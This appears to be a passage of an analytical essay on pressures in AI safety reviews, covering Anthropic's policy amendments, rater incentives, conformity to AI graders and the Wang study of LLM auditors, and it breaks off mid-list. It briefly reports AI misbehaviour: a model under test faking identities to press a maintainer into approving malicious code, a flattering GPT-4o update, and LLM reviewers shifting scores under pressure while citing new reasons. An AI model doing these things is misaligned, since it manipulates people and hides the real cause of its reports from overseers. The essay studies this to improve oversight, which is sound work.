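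The policy is much less specific about tests, samples and analysis. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) states that the company could not yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold. The thresholds are defined in words. One concerns models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Two careful reviewers could read the same test results and disagree about whether the help was significant, and the one who says yes would again have to defend a personal judgment.

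The threshold for models that speed up AI research shows how hard it is to fix such wording in advance. Anthropic (2026) keeps a dated list of amendments, which together with its other documents gives this sequence:

- Until February 2026, the first threshold was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Crossing it obliged the company to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing goals of its own.
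- On February 10, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. It added that ruling it out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.
- On February 24, version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one, a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one.
- On April 2, version 3.1 specified that "progress" meant the capabilities of AI systems and not the productivity of researchers.
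- On April 7, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company concluded that this model had not crossed the threshold either, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Its evidence included a survey of its own staff.
- On July 8, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) specified that the threshold is not crossed while overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. The changelog admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

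Anthropic gave reasons for these changes and described the April one as a clarification. But staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since February 24, so whoever settled the April wording could already have had a good idea of what the model could do. This does not show that anyone adjusted the definition to suit the model, but the definition came too late to rule that out, which is the main purpose of pre-registration.

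An earlier amendment was also awkwardly timed. In May 2025, the same month Anthropic first applied its third-level security standard to a model, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that standard had to withstand. It said it did this because the dangers in question did not depend on the few employees who might be able to steal a model.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

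The largest change in version 3.0 concerned what happens when safeguards are not ready. The original policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if Anthropic's models outgrew its ability to follow its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In version 3.0, Anthropic turned its more demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

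The main reason it gave was competition. If one developer stops while others continue, it argued, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) added three more reasons in its announcement. First, governments had acted slowly. Second, some of the stronger safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company. Third, the capability levels it had set in advance turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

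Williams and Freund also report that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger costly safeguards or even a pause. Severe consequences like these put little pressure on a reviewer who counts 12 successes out of 50, but a great deal on one who has to decide whether a model's help is "significant". When the threshold is vague, a rule with severe consequences can therefore leave the reviewer worse off than a milder rule would.

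Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken a promise, and that some now considered AI companies' safety commitments worthless. Williams and Freund thought a public pledge had made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to a company's reputation, and they worried that a report admitting to high risk would not cause the same outcry. They also feared that other companies would weaken their own commitments.

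How much Anthropic gave up depends on how binding the old commitment was. A footnote had allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, although it had been easy to get the impression that the company had bound itself. Williams and Freund concluded that openly dropping a commitment was better than keeping one the company would not follow. Anthropic replaced the old commitment with a promise of regular public risk reports and a list of safety goals that it describes as non-binding. It would still delay a highly capable model in certain cases, for example if it had a clear lead and could not make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained.

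Even without the pledge, Anthropic has since held back twice when no rule required it to. In April 2026 it decided not to release Mythos Preview to the general public, and said that the decision did not stem from the policy. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in November it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But the chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the November delay himself, and *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that it could be extended "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". That statement doesn't specify what result would justify a longer delay, so if the leadership is satisfied in January and a safety reviewer is not, the reviewer will have only their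 own judgment to point to.

Anthropic also plans to try out a fixed 14-day wait before it uses a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Checking whether 14 days have passed takes no judgment, so a junior employee could enforce this rule more easily, although people could still argue about which models count as significantly more powerful.

### When the rule no longer fits

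The main objection to fixed criteria is that people can only write rules for dangers they have thought of, and that tests become outdated as models improve. Anthropic raised this objection in October 2024 when it stopped using prespecified evaluations, arguing that predefined tests may miss emerging risks or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance.

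Mythos Preview is an example of the first problem. Version 3.0 had no threshold for cyberattacks, but six weeks after it took effect, Anthropic withheld the model largely because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. A committee that checked only the listed thresholds would have had no reason to stop the release. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o is another example. It passed its planned tests, then flattered users so much that the company withdrew it.

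A review can keep the protection of a fixed rule and still respond to surprises if it sets the terms for exceptions beforehand:

- Report the original verdict first. If the model failed the agreed rule, the committee should see that result before it reads any argument for setting the rule aside.
- Make it easier to add caution than to remove it. Any reviewer can ask for a delay over a fault that is not on the list, with a short written reason. Relaxing a rule takes the approval of someone who does not answer for the launch date.
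- Apply a relaxed rule only from the next model onward. This removes most of the benefit of changing a limit to let a particular model through. A stricter rule can apply at once.
- Decide in advance what an unclear result means. Anthropic did this in effect with biological risks, where it applied the stronger safeguards when it could not tell whether a model had crossed the threshold.
- Give each test an expiry condition, such as a score above 90% for two models in a row, and name the person who must replace it.

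Under these terms, if a rule is too strict because of an honest mistake, the developer must delay the current model or release it with safeguards it does not need. A committee could allow an exception for such mistakes, but teams under a deadline would then claim to have found one.

Recording exceptions also lets a chair see patterns across them. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed four ways it had fallen short of its own policy, including finishing an evaluation three days late and running tests that did not establish the required safety margin. It judged the risk minimal in each case. It also relaxed both requirements, extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six and replacing the fixed margin with informal estimates. It explained, plausibly, that frequent deadlines had led to rushed testing and that nobody could predict the margin reliably. If nearly all of a year's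 exceptions loosened the rules, and most came when a model was close to a limit, a chair has reason to suspect pressure even if each explanation sounds plausible.

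## Collecting judgments from raters

A limit fixed in advance still depends on the people who supply the scores. If raters decide which of a model's answers count as harmful, and they shade those decisions toward what colleagues or the client seem to want, a dangerous model can pass a strict rule. Suppose a developer wants to know how often a model gives unsafe medical advice. A typical rating job has six steps, and other people can influence the result at each of them:

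1. The developer writes guidelines with worked examples, and a vendor recruits and trains the raters. If every example of a good answer is long and polite, raters know what the client likes before they judge anything.
2. Several raters label each answer. Some tools show earlier ratings, so later raters no longer judge independently.
3. Software compares each rater's labels with the majority's and calculates a quality score.
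4. The vendor uses the score to decide who gets more work. It may also reject labels and refuse to pay for them.
5. A senior rater settles the split items. Raters who see these rulings as corrections learn to predict the senior rater.
6. Software merges the labels into one, usually by majority, and the developer may never find out that anyone disagreed.

Not every job includes all six. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers build their models, quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper whose researchers chose the most prolific workers with "master" status on Amazon's Mechanical Turk but did not filter workers by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality.

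### How a correct rater gets a bad score

Suppose an answer about painkillers gives a maximum daily dose that is too high. Four of five raters miss the error and mark the answer "fine". The fifth used to work in a pharmacy and marks it "faulty". If the vendor scores raters against the majority, it credits the four and counts the fifth rater's correct judgment as a mistake.

Single mistakes matter little, but they add up. In a hypothetical batch of 100 answers, 90 are sound and 10 contain a subtle fault. All five raters recognise the sound ones. The former pharmacy worker notices every fault, while each of the other four notices a given fault 20% of the time. If the pharmacy worker marks a faulty answer "faulty", the majority agrees only when at least two of the other four have also noticed the fault, which happens 18% of the time. Marking it "fine" matches the majority 97% of the time.

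| Rater | Agreement with the majority over 100 answers |
|---|---|
| Pharmacy worker who reports every fault | 91.8% |
| Ordinary rater who reports what they notice | 98.1% |
| Pharmacy worker who keeps quiet about the faults | 99.7% |
| Someone who clicks "fine" every time without reading | 99.7% |

If the vendor drops every rater whose agreement with the others is below 95%, it will drop only the best rater on the project. Raters who want to stay learn to predict what the others will say.

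Raters face almost no consequences for missing a fault, because hardly anyone traces it back to a single label, but they can lose work for objecting, even when the fault is real. Under the earlier formula for when objecting is worthwhile, they may have no incentive to speak up, however certain they are, and the developer is relying on their conscience.

### What raters stand to lose

AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and found a median wage of $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for time without tasks. Eighty-seven percent regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. More than half of those with a target time per task felt it was often too short for accurate work. AWU-CWA is a union and has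 a stake in such findings, but a hurried and untrained rater has good reason to guess the usual answer.

Workers often don't know what could lose them the job. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre relays a Business Insider report about a contractor who trained AI for Uber and lost the work after about a week, by email, with no reason given. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* describes algorithms that monitor data workers and make their jobs and wages unpredictable. The pressure isn't equally strong for everyone. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork*, which draws on research with European data workers, reports that about 8% depend entirely on this income.

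*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on data labelling and found a pattern it calls performative alignment. Workers who fear they will not get paid, particularly in poorer countries, suppress their own view and try to guess "what the requester wants". The review also mentions systems that check the worker instead of the work, by monitoring faces and even brainwaves. Interviews and surveys can establish that raters have a motive to guess the wanted answer, but not how many labels this changes.

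### Seeing other people's ratings

The best evidence on visible ratings comes from outside AI. *Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports an experiment on a news site where users vote comments up or down. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, the researchers spent five months giving 4,049 randomly chosen comments an upvote as soon as they appeared, giving 1,942 a downvote, and leaving 95,290 alone. A planted upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised the comment's final score by 25% on average. Planted downvotes attracted some further downvotes but also extra upvotes from users who seemed to be correcting them, and the two effects cancelled out.

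Part of this effect could not occur in a rating job, because a rater has to label every item in the queue, whereas a vote on a website can draw in people who would otherwise not have voted. Muchnik and colleagues found that both turnout and changed opinions contributed. Taylor's own summary, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013), adds that the planted votes did not seem to attract a different type of voter, and that the same groups of users changed their share of upvotes. The effect also varied by subject. According to MIT News, upvotes snowballed for comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not for those on economics, IT or general news.

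In a later experiment, people did not reliably correct unfair negative ratings. Glenski and Weninger (2016, *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*) planted random votes on Reddit. An upvote raised the final score of posts by 11% on average but did not raise that of comments, while a downvote lowered the score of posts by 5% and of comments by 37%. Reddit shows higher-scoring items to more people, so these figures reflect both how people judged an item and how many people saw it. In both experiments, a single early vote could change the outcome, but a developer cannot predict from them whether visible ratings would make its raters too lenient or too strict.

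Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, found that seeing other people's answers can undermine a group's judgment even when nearly every social motive is removed. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12, seated them in separate cubicles, and asked six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had recorded in 2006. Everyone answered each question five times. Between answers, the students saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing. They earned money only for accuracy, so they had no reason to please anybody.

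When students saw others' estimates, their own became more similar, but the groups' combined estimates did not become significantly more accurate. These students also became more confident than those who saw no one else's estimates, and the true answer ended up nearer the edge of the group's range.

This last effect would matter to anyone reading a set of severity scores. Suppose three raters score a fault 2, 4 and 9 out of 10, and its true severity is 8. After seeing each other's scores, they settle on 4, 5 and 6. The average is still 5, so it is no more accurate, but someone who saw only the revised scores would probably rule out a severity of 8, which the original scores showed was possible. Lorenz and colleagues found weaker effects on easier questions, so showing raters each other's scores should do the most harm on difficult items, where a developer most needs several opinions.

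Seeing earlier ratings can also lead raters to disagree just to look discerning. Kim and DellaPosta (2022), in *The Fickle Crowd*, analysed 1.66 million reviews from a website where enthusiasts rate beers publicly. Reviewers mostly confirmed earlier ratings, which shows that they share their peers' standards. But they tended to mark down beers that were already popular and highly rated, and Kim and DellaPosta argue that this makes a reviewer look more discerning than the crowd. *Here's How Social Pressures Shape Online Product Evaluations* (Rice Business) reports that the effect was stronger for beers that reviewers considered lowbrow, where disagreeing is less likely to make them look ignorant.

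This was not an experiment, and a beer's high early scores are partly luck, so later scores would tend to fall even if no rater wanted to impress anyone. The finding is still a reason to hide raters' names from each other as well as their ratings, because a rater who gains status by spotting what others missed may start to find faults that are not there.

### What happens to minority labels

Even if all five raters judge honestly and alone, a majority vote throws away most of what the minority noticed. In the batch of 100 answers, suppose now that all five raters are ordinary ones who notice 20% of the faults, and that each also marks 3% of sound answers "faulty" by mistake. The developer can choose how many "faulty" labels it takes to send an answer to an expert:

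| Labels needed | Faulty answers caught | Sound answers sent by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five (majority) | 6% | under 0.1% |
| Two of five | 26% | 0.8% |
| One of five | 67% | 14% |

The majority vote misses nearly all the faults, though two thirds of them were noticed by at least one rater. If one rater's label is enough to send an answer to the expert, the expert reads about 19 answers, of which 7 are faulty. The extra reading is worthwhile when a missed fault could kill someone, but not when the fault is a clumsy sentence.

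Raters often disagree about values or taste rather than about a fact that an expert could check. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a pool in which 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats. A model trained on the combined preferences becomes direct and suits the 40% badly. Majority votes by larger panels are more reliable on questions of fact, but on questions of taste they make this problem worse. With one rater per item, 40% of the labels favour caveats. The share falls to 32% with a majority vote of five raters and to 15% with 25.

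In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how much is lost when a pipeline keeps only one answer per question. Twenty Malaysians judged AI answers to 107 locally sensitive questions. Each question had three answers, and three people marked each answer as acceptable or not. On 79% of the questions, at least two answers had majority support, so keeping only one would discard an answer that most raters accepted. For example, both 1957 and 1963 are defensible dates for Malaysia's independence, depending on whether one means Malaya or the larger federation.

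Participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had approved answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the questions would have had two or more winners, close to the 79% observed. The 79% therefore reflects how readily people accept answers when they don't have to choose, and is not evidence of distinct cultural camps. It does suggest that asking "which is better?" hides that raters often find both answers acceptable.

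Small panels also make minority labels hard to interpret. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied social media posts that three people had each labelled as hateful, offensive or neither. It acknowledges that a 2–1 split could mean a real difference in standards or one person misreading the post. Five raters are not much better. If one of five objects, the share of all raters who would object could be from about 1% to 72%. If 20 of 100 object, the range narrows to about 13% to 29%, but the labels cost twenty times as much.

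### Designing the job

Most of the remedies are simple, but each costs something:

- Hide earlier ratings until a rater has submitted their own. Raters who have misread the guidelines will then go on misreading them for longer, because they cannot see that everyone else reads them differently. Practice items that do not count toward anything can catch some of this.
- Pay for time or completed items, whatever the labels are. The developer will pay for some careless work and needs another way to find it.
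- Store every label along with the merged one. Storage is cheap, but someone has to decide what a 3–2 split means for training or release, and should do so before seeing the results. Measuring a split accurately takes many more raters.
- Allow discussion only after private ratings, and keep both the first and the revised labels. This is slow, and raters in different time zones have to be available together. It is most useful where context decides the answer. Munir and colleagues cite work on hate speech in conflict zones, where raters disagreed on as many as 71% of items and local experts needed to talk them through.
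- Have the senior rater label split items before seeing how the others voted. The senior rater loses the benefit of their reasons at first, and has to look at the item twice.
- Ask someone outside the project to read the guidelines and guess which answers the client hopes for. If they can, the examples need rewriting, which may delay the job by a few days.

The main alternative to scoring raters by agreement is to score them on planted items with known answers. This means the developer pays for labels it doesn't need, and someone has to write new items before raters recognise the old ones.

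### Catching careless work without punishing dissent

Vendors have good reasons to check agreement between raters. Some raters click at random, some run several accounts, and some paste the task into a language model. The vendors behind *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public set of human preferences, took several measures to prevent raters from using language models. An agreement score covers every item, needs no answer key and costs almost nothing. Someone who clicks at random between two labels matches the majority about half the time, far less often than an attentive rater does.

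A score based on agreement between raters doesn't detect someone who always clicks "fine", and several accounts run by one person will agree with each other perfectly. Planted items, whose correct answers are already known, catch both random clickers and people who always click "fine". Suppose a rater gets 20 of them, half sound and half faulty, and must judge 15 correctly to pass. A random clicker passes 2% of the time, and someone who always clicks "fine" gets 10 right and fails. An attentive rater who is right 95% of the time fails about 3 times in 10,000. If one item in twenty is planted, the vendor needs 400 items from each rater before it can decide whether they pass.

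The source of the answers used to test raters' attention matters. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) selected test questions on which earlier raters had largely agreed, 13 or 14 out of 15 in one set. This is convenient, but it treats the majority's judgment as the correct answer. If an attentive rater has a one in ten chance of differing from the majority on each of four such questions, requiring four right answers would exclude about a third of attentive raters. A safer method is to take a sound answer and insert a checkable error, such as a wrong dose. A former pharmacy worker would then rightly score higher than the other raters.

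Another check is to show a rater the same item twice, some days apart. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that raters whose own ratings were more consistent judged content as more harmful overall. When its researchers simulated panels of five using only the more consistent half of raters, the majority verdict flipped on 17 prompts. Dropping inconsistent raters may therefore make a safety test stricter as well as less noisy, so a developer should decide whether to drop them before seeing the model's score.

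Used together, these checks separate people whom an agreement score confuses:

| Check | Clicks at random | Predicts the majority | Honestly disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with other raters | Low | High | Low on some kinds of item |
| Planted errors that most people miss | Fails | Fails | Passes if they know the subject |
| Same item shown twice | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |

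A low agreement score can then lead to a review of the rater's work instead of a punishment. The vendor keeps paying the rater while a reviewer reads, say, ten of the disputed items without knowing which label the majority chose. If the reviewer mostly sides with the rater, the rater gets credit and the other raters' labels need checking. If the disputed labels make no sense and the rater has also failed the planted items, the vendor can end the contract with much better evidence than a low score. At ten minutes an item, the review takes under two hours per case.

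The reviewer's job is easier if raters add a sentence explaining each unusual label, but giving reasons can be uncomfortable. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) asked raters to connect their judgments to their own identity and memories, and many felt exposed. One was uneasy until she heard that the platform would not share her data, while others found it easier to be open because they were anonymous. Requests for reasons should therefore be about the answer, not the rater, and every rater should get them equally often. If only those who disagree with the majority have to explain themselves, raters can earn the same money in less time by agreeing.

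## When the opinion to resist comes from an AI system

Hiding other raters' labels does little good if the screen shows an AI system's verdict instead. Suppose a reviewer would have scored a model's answer 7 out of 10 for danger, but first sees that an AI grader gave it a 2. The reviewer may lower their own score because the grader has been right about the last 200 answers. This is informational influence, and it is sensible as long as those answers resembled this one. Or the reviewer may still believe that 7 is right but enter 2, because the company chose the grader, wrote it into the procedure and treats its scores as the norm. This is normative influence, because the people who adopted the grader can disapprove of a different score, even though the grader itself cannot. A table of the grader's error rates might help a reviewer who trusts the grader too much, but not one who already thinks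 its score is wrong.

People who disagree with an approved tool can also lose pay. Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations even when correct* (2025) describes research by Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam, in which managers paid lower bonuses to workers who departed from AI advice, even when the workers' own decisions were better. The tool also gives a reviewer something to blame. In the earlier example, a solely responsible reviewer who loses standing even for a correct objection would speak up once the chance of harm was above 11%. If that reviewer can blame a missed harm on the grader's low score, and so bears only a third of the blame, the threshold rises to 33%.

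### Wrong advice on easy tasks

Liel and Zalmanson (2025), in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, tested whether machines exert normative influence, using a set-up inspired by conformity experiments like Asch's. In four studies, 1,445 online workers classified images and saw AI recommendations, some of them wrong. Many workers followed the wrong recommendations even though they could do the task perfectly without help, so trust in the machine's better judgment is a poor explanation for their behavior.

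In an earlier conference version, *Turning Off Your Better Judgement* (2023), Liel and Zalmanson reported three studies in which 1,085 workers followed wrong AI advice on 8.8% to 26.5% of tasks. Workers followed identical advice less often when they thought it came from people. Asch's subjects gave in more often, but they heard a roomful of people answer first, while these workers saw only a recommendation on a screen.

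To separate normative pressure from other causes, Liel and Zalmanson measured how uncomfortable the workers felt about disagreeing with the AI. This discomfort statistically explained part of the conformity. The evidence is only suggestive, because people who doubt what they saw can also feel uncomfortable about disagreeing. Some workers may also have conformed to save effort. Workers conformed less when they thought their decisions had a large effect on real life, perhaps because they were readier to defy the AI or because they looked at the images more carefully.

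Telling raters what their labels will decide is a low-effort measure for easy items, but it may backfire on hard ones, as the prize for accuracy did in Baron, Vandello and Brunsman's experiment.

### Experts who check an AI system's marks

The workers in those studies had no special expertise. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a pre-registered experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise in their own subject, a list showing which of its five parts were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Half the teachers saw work that deserved an 8 and the other half saw work that deserved a 2, so the suggested mark was always 3 points too low or too high. A randomly assigned label attributed the mark to either a colleague or an AI system. The teachers then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured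 how far it was from the fair one.

| Suggested mark | Average error, "colleague" label | Average error, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased the error on harsh marks by 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. Before this adjustment, the averages differ by only 14%. The label made no statistically significant difference to lenient marks.

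For a safety review, the size of the errors under both labels matters more than the 22%, the study's main result. Even with a checklist, teachers left much of the error uncorrected when they thought a colleague had made it. They did worst on lenient marks, whoever had supposedly given them, and a lenient mark is the closer parallel to an AI grader calling a dangerous answer safe. No group graded the same exercise without a suggested mark, so it is unclear how much of the error came from seeing the 5.

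It is also unclear why the AI label mattered. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI grader as able and responsible. But they also report that teachers rated the AI below a human colleague on ability, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The teachers answered these questions after grading, so their answers may partly have been attempts to justify the grades they had just given. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, told the psychology news site PsyPost, "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant" (Dolan, 2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*). A reviewer who speaks sceptically about AI may therefore still defer to it. The effect was clearest among teachers who were younger, had higher degrees or felt confident with technology. The differences between such groups were uncertain, but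 a chair has no reason to expect from them that technical confidence will protect a reviewer.

Experts can also trust AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that showing them the predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists also mistakenly treated the predictions as independent of their own information. A person and an AI system whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only 1.3 independent reviewers, by the formula for the effective number of reviewers. A general warning to distrust AI would have led the radiologists to give the predictions even less weight, and would not have corrected their assumption of independence.

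### Panels of AI advisers

A developer can ask several AI systems instead of one. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested how people use such a panel. In 50 cases from real data, participants in Japan judged whether a person earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet again. They recorded an answer, read advice from one, three or five AI systems, and then answered again. Each AI system was a simple statistical model that was right on exactly 70% of the cases, and a language model wrote the explanations. Without advice, participants were right 64% of the time.

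Showing people more AI systems did not consistently improve their accuracy. On the income task, people who saw three systems were right 73.7% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those who saw one. People who saw three also did better on the dating task, but the difference on the reoffending task was not significant. Those who saw five did not do significantly better than those who saw one on any task.

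Agreement within the panel mattered more. The following figures are for three advisers, and cover only the cases where a participant's first answer differed from the panel's majority:

| | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority right: participant switched to it, panel unanimous | 90% | 54% | 59% |
| Majority right: participant switched to it, panel split 2–1 | 46% | 31% | 37% |
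| Majority wrong: participant kept their right answer, panel unanimous | 21% | 42% | 32% |
| Majority wrong: participant kept their right answer, panel split 2–1 | 60% | 75% | 65% |

One dissenting adviser roughly doubled or tripled the share of people who held on to a correct answer, but also made people reject good advice. The two effects nearly cancelled out. When participants initially disagreed with the majority, their final answers were right 53% to 57% of the time after unanimous advice and 47% to 51% after split advice.

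With five advisers, a single dissenter again weakened conformity on two of the three tasks. On the reoffending task, people switched to the panel's answer 67% of the time when it was unanimous, and to the majority's answer 38% of the time when the panel split 4–1. Their accuracy on these disputed cases was 67% with a unanimous panel but 37% with a 4–1 split, because the majority they resisted was often right. Conformity helped when the advice was accurate, and unanimous panels were usually accurate. Over all cases, advice from a 4–1 panel still improved people's answers, but advice from a 3–2 panel did not. Participants also became less confident after a 3–2 split on the income and reoffending tasks.

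Tsuchiya and Baba did not choose which cases would split the panel. The AI systems probably agreed more often on easy cases, so some of the difference between unanimous and split advice comes from the cases themselves. An experiment that randomly added a dissenter to the panel on the same case would better separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of the case.

Most of the influence seems to have been informational. Participants rated the pressure they felt from the AI systems between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Those who felt more pressure switched more often in only one of the six groups that saw several advisers. Giving the advisers faces, names and a chatty tone did not change how much people relied on them. But no participant's employer had approved the panel, so the experiment provides little evidence about the pressure an official tool creates at work.

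### A language model as the reviewer

A developer might hope to avoid social pressure by giving the reviewer's job to a language model, which has no career to protect. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, tested eight models in twelve configurations, with some models run at more than one level of reasoning. Each played a senior associate auditing a fictional manufacturer and estimated a reserve, such as the money set aside to cover unpaid customer bills. In every case the company had recorded a smaller reserve than the audit team expected. In one, it had recorded $850,000 and the team expected about $1.95 million.

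After the model gave its estimate, it received a message that someone considered the figure too high or too low, with no reason given. This person was the partner in charge, a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another audit firm or the client's finance chief. Auditors should not change an estimate without new evidence, so any change beyond that produced by a neutral request to confirm the estimate was a response to pressure.

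The partner's bare disagreement significantly shifted the average estimate in nine of the twelve settings. Disagreement from the colleague and from the outside reviewer each shifted it in seven, although only three of the colleague's seven results remain significant after correction for multiple tests. The size of the shift, which Wang measured as a percentage of the gap between the company's figure and the audit team's, varied widely. Compared with the neutral request, the partner's message moved the average estimate by about 1 percentage point for GPT-6 Astra, 24 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 67 for Gemma 4 with reasoning.

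The client had much less success. When the finance chief pushed for a figure closer to the company's own, the GPT-6 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never lowered their estimates. Claude Haiku 5.5 lowered them in about a third of trials and Qwen3.8 in about a quarter.

Some messages also hinted at a reward, either a promotion from the partner or a job at the client's company. The models moved less after these hints than after an irrelevant remark of similar length, and they were 41 percentage points more likely to refer the matter to a superior. Both hints included praise, and an earlier filler sentence that implied approval also reduced movement, so for several models the smaller shift may have nothing to do with the reward. The increase in referrals is clearer evidence that the models treated the hint as improper.

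For a safety review, the direction of the movement matters as much as its size. The GPT-6 models and Claude Opus moved almost only toward the more cautious figure, while Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku, Gemma and Qwen with reasoning moved both ways. If the same held for danger scores, a manager could talk the second group down from 7 to 4 just by calling the 7 too high. Wang's experiment didn't test what would happen if that manager also wanted the launch to go ahead. The colleagues in it had no stated interest in the outcome, and the one challenger who did was an outsider. The experiment also used a single push on one kind of task and had no human comparison group.

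The written record can hide this influence. When a model changed its estimate, it usually derived the new figure from the case materials, and it mentioned the challenger in only a minority of explanations. If a human safety reviewer tells an AI reviewer that its score is too high, the AI may return a lower score with new reasons. The committee then sees two reviewers who agree, although it has only the human's opinion. Two AI reviewers that check each other could reach agreement in the same way.

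Wang proposes telling the model to treat a challenge without evidence as a request for evidence, not as a reason to revise, but has not tested whether this works. Before relying on an AI reviewer, a developer can test the instruction by having some people call a score too high and others call the same score too low, without giving a reason. Model updates can change the result, so the developer should repeat the test after each one. The committee should see the first score and every challenge as well as the final explanation.

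AI systems can also put pressure on people. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that a model under test had created fake online identities to press a software maintainer into approving malicious code. The maintainer refused, according to the legal news service Out-Law.

### Setting up a review with AI advice

Reviewers should record their own judgment before they see the AI system's. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI decision if they see it before forming their own. Answering first does not guarantee that people will keep a correct answer, however. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants always answered first, and on the income task they still gave up 79% of their correct answers when a unanimous panel was wrong.

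The reviewer's first score is still useful because the committee can go back to it. If a reviewer changes a score after seeing the AI system's, they should write down which fact in the item they had missed. If they hadn't missed anything, the committee can count the first score and the AI system's score separately. Also counting the revised score would count the AI system's opinion twice. This process takes time because the reviewer has to judge each item from scratch, which the developer may have bought the AI system to avoid. A compromise is to ask for a first judgment on a random sample of items and on every item where a mistake could cause serious harm.

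If there are several AI advisers, reviewers should see where the advisers disagree. Four scores of 2 and one of 9 average 3.4, which looks like mild concern and hides the one adviser with a serious concern. Tsuchiya and Baba recommend drawing attention to the minority view. Their results suggest using a few advisers for this and sending near-even splits to a second person with more time. They also warn that copied AI systems can create an "artificial majority", so five runs of one model should not be shown as five opinions.

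Overriding the AI system should take a reviewer no more work than agreeing with it, so, as with raters, requests for explanations should not depend on whether the reviewer agrees. If a reviewer handles 100 items, disagrees with the AI system on 10 and has to spend ten minutes explaining each disagreement, they could save 100 minutes by agreeing with everything. If they instead have to explain their decisions on a random fifth of all items, the explanations take about 200 minutes whatever they decide.

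Managers also need to stop treating overrides as errors. They can check a sample of both agreements and overrides against what later turned out to be true. They can also hold a reviewer equally responsible for a wrong verdict whether the reviewer agreed with the AI system or overrode it. Otherwise, agreeing would remain safer for the reviewer even if overriding took no extra time.

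## Red-teamers and outside evaluators who depend on the developer

Developers also ask outside evaluators to red-team their models and review them for safety. These evaluators have no manager at the developer and no share in the launch plan, so they should find it easier to disagree than employees would. They are still vulnerable to reputational pressure, because the developer decides what they can see, how long they have, what they may publish and whether it invites them back.

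### What the developer controls

Six ordinary business decisions can soften a finding without anyone asking for it:

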